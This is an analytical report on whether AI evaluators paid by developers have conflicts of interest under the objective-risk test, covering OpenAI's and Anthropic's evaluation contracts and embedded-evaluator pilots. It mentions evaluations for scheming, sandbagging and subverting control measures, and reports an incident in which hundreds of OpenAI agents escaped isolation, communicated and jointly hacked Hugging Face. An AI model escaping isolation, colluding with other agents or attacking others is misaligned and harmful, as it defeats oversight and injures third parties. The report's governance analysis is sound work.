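# Conflicts of interest in AI evaluation: can evaluators paid by the developers they assess meet the objective-risk test?

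## What the objective-risk test says

A conflict of interest arises when people rely on a professional's judgment and the professional stands to gain or lose depending on what that judgment is. A doctor may own shares in the company whose drug she prescribes, and an accountant is paid by the company whose books he checks. Medicine, law and accounting all have rules for such situations, although the term is fairly recent. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, date the first court case to use it in roughly its present sense to 1949, and they know of no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for it before 1971.

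Companies that develop the most capable AI models let outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test those models for dangerous abilities or review the companies' safety practices. Some developers pay the evaluators who assess them. Whether a paid evaluator has a conflict of interest, and how much it matters, depends on what counts as a conflict.

### The definition

The most useful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, in a 2009 text by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest. The committee drew on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who set out his account in *Understanding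 Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) and restated it in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). Under the resulting rule, which this report calls the objective-risk test, the circumstances alone establish a conflict, without proof of bias or bad intent.

The primary interest is whatever the professional's judgment ought to serve. For a doctor, that is the patient's welfare; for a researcher, the integrity of the research; and for someone who tests an AI model, an accurate account of what the model can do and what risks it carries. Two primary interests can also clash. A doctor who keeps a contagious patient's secret may leave somebody else in danger, and neither duty always takes priority. The National Academies committee calls this a conflict of obligation and distinguishes it from a conflict of interest. An evaluator who has found a dangerous ability, and who cannot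 decide between warning the public and keeping the details from people who would misuse them, faces a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest.

Secondary interests include nearly everything else that could sway the judgment: income, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends or students. Most are respectable within limits and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly than ambition or friendship, and because companies exert most of their influence through it. Neither Thompson nor the committee thinks money is more corrupting than the other secondary interests.

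Influence is undue when the secondary interest gets too much weight and distorts the pursuit of the primary one. This can happen even when the sum is small. The committee cites social science research suggesting that small gifts may affect decisions, and that the people affected may not realize it. Calling influence "undue" is a judgment about a kind of situation, not a numerical probability, so the committee wants policies to specify which relationships they cover rather than only tell people to avoid undue influence.

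Because this definition concerns risk, a conflict exists before the professional has decided anything, and it persists even if every decision turns out well. Whether there is a conflict is judged from experience of other people in similar positions. A claim of conflict, in Thompson's phrase, "expresses a tendency", and a rule against the danger can be justified even if the danger materializes in relatively few cases. So an evaluator who wants to deny that a developer's fee creates a conflict has to argue that such fees do not tend to sway people in that position, rather than point to a spotless personal record.

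### Why circumstances, and not motives or results

Thompson's first answer to people with a conflict of interest, who often say they would never let money affect their work, is that nobody can check. A professional decision involves many considerations, and the patients or readers who depend on it usually do not know the person who made it. Even if they did, they would find it almost impossible to tell which consideration decided the outcome. Decision makers are not always fully aware of their own motives either, so even a sincere denial is weak evidence.

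An institution that tried to find out anyway would have to investigate the dealings of everyone involved, and Thompson doubts that it could hold fair hearings without violating their privacy and taking them away from more important work. A general rule for everybody in the same position avoids these problems. It also covers people whom money would never have influenced, just as a rule against judges hearing their brothers' cases covers judges who would have been fair. Thompson accepts this because such rules are meant to spare everyone the individual inquiry.

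A professional could make a better objection by accepting that motives are off limits but asking to be judged on results rather than finances. Thompson and the committee reply that many of the people affected cannot judge the results, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The committee adds that many research decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons for each option, so a reviewer would find no clear error even if money had decided the matter. Conflict rules are also meant to sustain public confidence in professional judgment, as well as protect its integrity, and sound research may fail to persuade anyone if the researcher's financial stake is prominent.

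The first two replies are much weaker where a competent outsider can repeat the work quickly and cheaply. The point about close calls holds up better, because repeating a test does not show whether the tester should have chosen a different one. The point about trust depends on how audiences react, and Thompson himself notes that patients who learn of a conflict may become more trusting, even when they should be wary.

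### What a finding of conflict does not allege

If the test ignores motives, a finding of conflict is not an accusation. The committee calls it "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Doctors and researchers still take offence, and some institutions have switched to softer phrases such as "relationships with industry". The committee disliked these phrases because they hide the risk. Lawyers seem calmer about conflicts. Davis and Johnston write that every lawyer sometimes finds that taking on a client would create a conflict, and nobody thinks less of the lawyer for that. Lawyers face censure only if they go ahead without dealing with the conflict.

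Proving actual bias requires separate evidence. Davis and Johnston report an example from the law professor Kevin McMunigal, in which a lawyer in a high-profile criminal case accepts a lucrative deal for a book about it. The prosecution then offers a settlement that is clearly in the client's interest, but the lawyer, whose book would probably sell better after a trial, advises the client to refuse. McMunigal complains that the profession calls both the book deal and the bad advice a "conflict of interest". He would keep the term for the book deal, which a "risk rule" should govern, and leave the bad advice to a "harm rule" on incompetence or disloyalty. Thompson likewise holds that once a gift or a stock option has actually distorted someone's judgment, the offence is a different one, such as negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery.

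An AI evaluator's contract with a developer may be enough to show a conflict of interest. To show bias, a critic would need further evidence, such as a record that the evaluator dropped an unwelcome result to please the developer. The contract therefore does not prove that any report is flawed, and the conflict remains even after a run of excellent reports.

People also confuse the test with appearance. Many codes tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict, and both Thompson and the committee want to drop the phrase. In one sense every conflict is a matter of appearance, because the people who judge it cannot see motives. But contrasting apparent with actual conflicts suggests that nothing is wrong until someone gives in to temptation. It also invites charges from people who don't know the facts. For example, an evaluator whose director happens to share a surname with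 a developer's chief executive may look suspicious to a stranger but has no conflict. Thompson would limit charges to circumstances specified in advance by rules based on past experience. Reasonable people would interpret those rules using relevant public facts.

A rule that exists partly to keep the public's confidence cannot simply disregard appearances, but many members of the public have not checked the facts. Thompson addresses this tension by appealing to the judgment of a reasonable person, and auditors have built their whole standard around a similar figure.

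### Three thresholds

The medical committee requires only "a risk" for a conflict to exist, which taken literally is a very low bar. Thompson's version is stricter, requiring circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk". The difference matters less because the committee also grades conflicts by severity, so a trivial one can be identified and then left alone.

The threshold for a conflict is higher for American lawyers. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer has a conflict if one client's case is directly adverse to another's. Otherwise, the ABA's *Rule 1.7* requires a "significant risk" that the lawyer's other duties or personal interests will leave the representation "materially limited". An official comment, in the version that appears in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, explains that the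 mere possibility of later harm does not by itself require the lawyer to disclose anything or seek consent. It gives the example of a lawyer asked to set up a joint venture for several people, whose loyalty to all of them is likely to prevent the lawyer from recommending every position that any one of them might take. Ruling out those options creates the conflict, whether or not anyone ends up worse off.

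Auditors, the accountants who certify companies' financial statements, are held to a different kind of standard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2021), refuses to recognise an auditor as independent if the auditor is in fact incapable of objective and impartial judgment on the engagement, or if a "reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude as much. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, has them acting as the client's management or staff, or makes them the client's advocate. The SEC does speak of independence "in appearance", a word Thompson objects to, but the imagined investor knows all the relevant facts, so gossip and coincidence don't count.

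The international code also uses an outsider's judgment, but at a later stage. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA (2025), first has accountants identify "threats" from the circumstances. These include the self-interest threat, where a financial or other interest may sway them, and the familiarity threat, where a long or close relationship makes them too sympathetic. Accountants must then consider whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably agree that they still comply with the code's principles. This third party need not be an accountant but must have enough knowledge and experience to assess the accountant's conclusions impartially, and weighs what the accountant knew or should have known at the time. If the third party would probably agree, the threat is at an "acceptable level". Because the code allows some threats to be acceptable, its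 approach is closer to the medical committee's than to the SEC's.

The SEC's wording may change. Earlier amendments left this general standard untouched, as the Center for Audit Quality (2021), a US group for public company auditors, noted at the time. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that new staff guidance was coming. The SEC may also revisit the rules themselves but would propose nothing before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), published in July.

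### An invented evaluator

An evaluator might earn $5 million a year, including a fixed fee of $3 million from one developer. The developer owes the fee regardless of the test results, under a contract that the two sides renew every year.

The medical committee's threshold is easy to meet here. The lawyers' threshold, borrowed by analogy, is probably met too, because dependence on one payer for 60 percent of income looks like a significant risk, though someone could argue that a fixed fee does not "materially limit" what the evaluator reports. The auditors' threshold is harder to judge. Companies hire and pay their own auditors, and the accounting rules are written on that basis, so an informed investor would be unlikely to conclude from a fee alone that an evaluator is incapable of impartial judgment. The investor would worry about the share of income that comes from one payer. Davis and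 Johnston note criticism that the US accountants' code, as it stood in 2009, failed to address how much one client's fees matter to a firm. One observer they quote pointed out that the Houston office of the audit firm Arthur Andersen was taking in $1 million a week from Enron, the energy company whose collapse helped bring on federal regulation of auditors.

If a conflict exists, its severity depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Thompson and the committee use the same six factors to judge this. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the relationship and the professional's discretion. Harm depends on the value of the primary interest, the scope of the consequences and the extent of accountability.

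The first factor is the value of the payment relative to the evaluator's income. Three million dollars would be a small sum to a giant accounting firm, but it equals most of this evaluator's payroll. The committee is less concerned about money that goes to an institution under oversight than about money that supplements an individual's income, but the difference matters less in a small organisation, where people would probably lose their jobs if the contract ended. The fixed fee reduces the incentive to report favourably, since no finding can change this year's payment, but the prospect of renewal restores part of that incentive. If the evaluator believes that a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90 percent to 70 percent, the report has an expected cost of 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000, in the following year alone. That is 12 percent of annual income, and the incentive exists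 even if nobody at the developer makes a threat. This calculation does not show how much bias such a sum would produce. In 2009 Thompson knew of no systematic evidence relating the level of pay to the risk of bias, and treated "more money, more influence" as a reasonable assumption within a normal range.

The scope of the relationship means its length and depth. A multiyear consulting agreement or a seat on a company's board is worse than a one-off grant, so the first year of the invented evaluator's contract is less troubling than the eighth. The factors can also conflict. A single five-year contract would tie the two organisations together for longer, but it would spare the evaluator the yearly worry about renewal.

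Discretion is freedom in making the decisions that matter. The lead investigator in a clinical trial has a great deal of it, and often exercises it out of sight, when choosing which patients to admit, which outcomes to measure, whether to blame the drug for a side effect and what to report. A lab technician has little. An evaluator has discretion like the investigator's if it designs its own tests, decides how hard to try to elicit an ability before concluding that the model lacks it, and words the summary. An evaluator that runs a published set of tests in a prescribed way has far fewer decisions that a fee could influence.

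When assessing harm, the test considers the value of the primary interest, which here is an accurate account of the model's risks. That value depends on which risks are being tested. Failing to detect that a model can help someone make a pathogen is far worse than failing to detect that it tends to write clumsy prose. The scope of the consequences depends on who acts on the report. The committee compares a medical practice guideline, which may affect millions of patients, with a single prescription, which affects one. A report that decides whether a developer releases a model to the public is more like the guideline. Accountability depends on who can check the report. If only the developer and the evaluator ever have access to the model and the full results, nobody else can. A second evaluator improves accountability only if it is effective and has no conflict of its own, which rules out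 one that depends on the same developer's fees.

The conflict is serious under the less favourable of these assumptions. Neither Thompson nor the committee offers weights or a formula, so two careful people could disagree about how serious it is. The factors do show which facts would change the answer. If the developer's fee were cut to $50,000, the evaluator ran a standard test set, and a university laboratory with no ties to either side repeated the work, there might still be a conflict under the medical definition, but hardly anyone would need to worry about it.

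### What to do about a conflict

Thompson sorts the remedies for conflicts of interest into disclosure, management and prohibition. These are often combined, with stricter measures for more severe conflicts, but knowing that a conflict is serious is not enough to choose a remedy.

Disclosure should give the people affected enough information to judge the severity of a conflict. The invented evaluator would need to disclose the amount it was paid, that amount's share of its income, the renewal terms and who chose the tests. Saying only that the developer "provided support" would not be enough. The committee similarly objects to researchers reporting payments of "over $20,000" when the true figure is $200,000. Even full disclosure has limits, because readers may not know how to interpret it and may have no other report to consult.

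Management includes selling a shareholding, limiting the conflicted person to tasks that only they can do, or setting up independent oversight. Thompson warns that without sustained oversight, management "turns into simply permitting". Prohibition excludes the person from the work, fully or partly. For example, a scientist who holds the patent on a drug might be barred from leading its trial but still be allowed to advise on the dose.

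The choice also depends on what the relationship contributes. The committee would let a patent holder help design an early trial if the holder's knowledge is necessary to run it safely and oversight has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, though it expects such cases to be exceptional. A defender of paid evaluation could argue similarly for the only team able to run a difficult test, but would then have to explain what reduces the risk.

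The professions differ over remedies as well as thresholds. A lawyer can often proceed with the client's informed written consent if the lawyer reasonably believes that competent and diligent representation is still possible, but no consent allows one lawyer to represent both sides in the same litigation. Accountants may rely on disclosure and consent in much of their work, but not in audits, because, as Davis and Johnston explain, an auditor's first obligation is to the public. Under IESBA's rules, accountants facing an unacceptable threat must remove its cause, apply safeguards that actually reduce it, or decline the work. If outsiders rely on the hypothetical evaluator's report as investors rely on an audit, the developer's consent does not remedy the conflict.

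## How outside evaluators of AI models are paid, chosen and bound

Developers and evaluators keep most of their contracts private. The public knows about them only from company announcements, evaluators' statements and some contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025.

### What the evaluators do

The excerpts come at the end of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which also describes the work the company asks outsiders to do. Some organisations run their own tests on a model before its release and report on a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, they examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it schemed or deceived the people overseeing it, how well it could plan laboratory work and how good it was at hacking. The tests included one from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks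 AI models can complete, and a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

In other cases, outside evaluators review the developer's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could push it in biology or hacking. It then asked outside assessors to check the method and results rather than repeat the work. The review took several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations, which changed the final procedure, and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

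OpenAI also asks individual experts to try a model and fill in a survey. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts worked through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They scored how much its answers would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Among outside evaluators, teams that design their own tests have the most discretion, and experts who answer a survey have the least. The gpt-oss reviewers were probably in between, but hardly anyone could check their judgment because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to repeat the experiments.

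### From invitation to publication

Normally, the developer invites an evaluator to assess its model. Most of the evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* were partnerships with the model's developer. The exceptions were evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, which METR could test without the developer's help because anyone can download them. Evaluators need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to access either company's unreleased models.

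The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives access to the model. By default, OpenAI provides the version it intends to release. If the assessment requires more, OpenAI may also provide versions without the usual safety measures, some of its own test results, or the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). Some assessors used the chain of thought to identify cases of scheming or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) that they might otherwise have missed.

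After testing a model, the evaluator sends a draft report to the developer. OpenAI reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and evaluators cannot publish them without its approval. OpenAI usually summarises the findings in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The evaluator may also publish its own longer report, as METR did on GPT-5.

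Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask whether an evaluator can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue its work without anyone else's approval. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. None of the projects or exercises was a commercial engagement with a frontier developer, so the finding applies to such engagements only by analogy. But an evaluator of an unreleased model is in much the same position, since it can choose its methods but needs the developer's consent for nearly everything else.

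### OpenAI's 2025 terms

OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and some decline it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although it takes free access and model usage. OpenAI pays in cash or by subsidizing the use of its models, for example with API credits (prepaid usage). OpenAI says it pays because assessors need stable funding. It also says payment never depends on the results, so these are non-contingent fees, like the invented evaluator's. It does not give the amounts or discuss how an assessor's past findings affect its chances of further work.

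Credits give the developer more control than cash does, though they seem more innocent because nobody can pay salaries with them. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for the funded period, but count a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's because the provider can withdraw them.

The contract excerpts appear to come from at least two agreements, since one calls the evaluator the "Supplier" and another the "Receiving Party". Under the supplier agreement, the evaluator may use its work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the publication in writing. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpted clause does not limit the review to those grounds.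 An evaluator with an unwelcome finding would therefore have to trust OpenAI to keep to them, unless another part of the contract protects the evaluator.

The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator created by using them. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the proposed publication date, so launching a model can remove some results from this part of the definition. But another clause treats all of the evaluator's work product as confidential, whichever model it concerns.

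The same clause also covers the terms of the agreement. On a plain reading, an evaluator could not publish its own fee without OpenAI's permission, so OpenAI can prevent the full disclosure that Thompson recommends. OpenAI volunteered these excerpts, which is more than most companies have done, but the excerpts include no prices.

The other agreement, apparently written for researchers, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A researcher may also publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a version of the model generally available to the public. If the law or a court requires disclosure, the researcher may comply but must try to limit it and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

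Clauses like these would be normal in a contract with a software supplier, but they are a problem here because the public relies on the evaluator's opinion of the developer, and the developer decides whether the public can read it. Developers do have good reasons to keep some findings private, since details of a dangerous ability could help people misuse it.

### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

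The broadest evidence on funding is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68 percent were internal, meaning that the developers evaluated themselves, and about 166 were not.

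The same few outside evaluators assess models from multiple developers, and some have received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Their money comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In a statistical comparison, this concentration was significantly greater than chance alone would produce. The comparison is a weak test, since funders of a young and specialised field would hardly pick recipients at random. The concentration does show that an evaluator that loses one funder has few others to turn to.

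The paper acknowledges that it could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed payments would make developers' share of the funding look smaller than it is. Developers also write the system cards, so any outside test they chose not to cite would be missing. The count also treats a month-long investigation and an automated quiz alike, so the 68 percent figure doesn't measure how much developers' own tests influenced release decisions.

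### Evaluators move inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that until recently outsiders mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It argues that this misses risks that depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. METR had already tried a broader approach in early 2026, with a pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

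Pressure for deeper access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation company Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but GovAI reached a similar one.

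In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, the consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. The fee Accenture will receive for evaluating Anthropic is not public.

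Anthropic is paying for its independent evaluator's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet.

Accenture and Anthropic have other business with each other. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it presumably benefits when clients trust the products it works with.

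A month later, Anthropic set out its criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators need expertise in frontier models and independence, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture qualifies depends on how much dependence is too much. A large consulting firm could probably survive losing one client, but operational dependence is harder to rule out if many of its programmers rely on that client's tool every day. The objective-risk test is stricter than Anthropic's criteria, because a valuable relationship can create a risk of undue influence well before it amounts to dependence. In American auditing, a mutual interest between auditor and client is also one of the first things the SEC looks for.

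METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced in October, is quite different. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that the company's own risk teams use. The publication terms, quoted in Sizov's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), give Anthropic no veto over METR's reports but let it require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. They also let METR publicly describe and criticise the redactions without revealing what they hide.

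Anthropic had much more power under the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

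Anthropic redacted far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report published in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories announced in October.

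The evaluator with the broader legal freedom published the report with more information missing. This can happen because deeper access gives an evaluator more secrets to leave out. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they still cannot check the reasoning themselves, and METR's refusal of payment does not make that any easier.

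SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and the company was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. There is no public information on whether Anthropic pays SecureBio. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publishing rights than it gives METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its expectations of outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

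Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most complete terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to sell evaluations to developers if it discloses the payment, but as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

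OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security. It also decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes. It is an effective check if its members act on what they read, but the public will not see the unredacted version. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations.

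Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the evaluators can establish it independently. Apollo Research can tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest.

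METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI defined the run and METR's access, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use Goodfire's platform to help monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

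Whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research or Goodfire for this phase is not publicly known. If the 2025 policy still applies, it offered to.

Critics were more concerned about access than about money. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

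### The arrangements compared

The developer, not a regulator or other third party, picked the evaluator in every arrangement below. The evaluators could refuse, and some negotiated their terms.

| Developer and evaluator | Who pays | Planned length | Who can redact or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and its assessors under the 2025 terms | OpenAI offers payment to all; some decline | Varies | OpenAI approves publications |
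| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic; fee not public | Investment planned over five years | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic and METR | No payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and access | Ongoing | Anthropic can redact but has no veto |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Exact terms not publicly known |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Not publicly known | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
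| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR | No payment | Two assessments, the second provisional | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

No public termination terms are known for any of these arrangements, so the table has no column for who can end the work. Transluce's list of conditions, for example, covers escalation of disputes but not early termination. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that Anthropic could revoke at its discretion any authority METR has over it. A month later, Anthropic announced METR's terms, which gave up a veto over reports, but that concession does not guarantee that METR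 will keep its desks and laptops. Unless a contract or a law prevents it, a developer can withdraw an embedded evaluator's access.

Short engagements reduce this worry but make renewal a bigger one. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce has six weeks for its pilot with OpenAI, and the two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. They had not settled the details of that assessment when Transluce announced the pilot, so Transluce may be negotiating access for it while writing its first report on OpenAI.

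## The case against taking the developer's money, and who could pay instead

If a developer chooses an evaluator, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the evaluator's income depends on an organisation that would prefer a good report. Under the objective-risk test, that is enough to establish a conflict of interest.

A conflict of interest doesn't by itself show that evaluators should turn the money down. Many arrangements count as conflicts under the test, and the professions tolerate many of them. A critic who wants evaluators to refuse the fee has to explain why disclosure or oversight would not be enough. The best explanation is that an evaluator's only product is a judgment, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the work behind it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the organisation prepared its Frontier Risk Report with access to four developers' most capable internal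 models and to nonpublic information such as how the companies used them. Readers cannot repeat that work, so they have to decide how far to trust the report from the conditions under which METR wrote it, and the source of the money is one of the few conditions they can see.

If the evaluator disclosed the developer's payment, readers would know to discount the report, but not by how much or in which passages. An overseer would need the same access as the evaluator and would also have to be independent, so its funding would pose the same problem. If the evaluator refuses the money, readers only have to check that the developer didn't pay it.

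The case for refusing the developer's money is weaker for models that anyone can download, because a university laboratory could redo a lenient test and embarrass both the evaluator and the developer. So it is strongest for unreleased models and for reviews of what happens inside a company.

Payment also affects who gets the work. Suppose ten evaluators are all honest but differ in how hard they test a model before concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability. If developers hire the three least demanding, every published report will be sincere, but the public will still get an overly favorable picture of the models' safety. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, makes the related point that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them with worse work. The commentator stands to gain from rules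 that keep cheap competitors out, but the mechanism is still plausible.

Refusing payment does little about this problem, though, because a developer that pays nothing can still decide which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them back. The selection argument therefore supports taking that choice away from the developer, which is a much bigger reform than refusing payment.

### How METR does without the developers' money

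METR is the main example of an evaluator that refuses developers' money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from frontier company employees or donations made at their direction. It is funded by donations, plus a small income from advising the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act.

The rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, with constraints such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the gifts below half of METR's funding. That limit would allow an evaluator to get 45 percent of its income from the staff of the companies it assessed, which the present ban prevents. Such an evaluator would be nearly as exposed as the invented one with its 60 percent, particularly since many of these employees own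 shares in their employer.

METR gives two reasons for its policy in *Why donate?*. It says that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy, and that independent funding has let it pursue the research it finds most promising. Critics of paid evaluation rarely mention the second reason, but it may matter as much as the first, because clients pay for answers to their own questions. An AI company seems unlikely to have commissioned one of METR's better-known studies, a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

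METR has a separate policy for conflicts of interest among its own staff, which refusing fees from companies doesn't address. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's central passage. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is closer to the SEC's informed-investor test than to the medical committee's "a risk" test, because it allows small conflicts that wouldn't bother a reasonable reader.

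Barnes explains that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, so it has to compete with the labs' fast-rising pay, and fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. The developers therefore affect how much money METR needs, even though they don't fund it.

### Are free tokens payment?

METR does accept one valuable thing from developers, which it calls "significant free tokens". A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word, and companies charge for the use of their models by the token.

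The best-documented case is METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined in hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment for this, but a footnote adds that the investigators used roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse and delegated much of the work to AI agents. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

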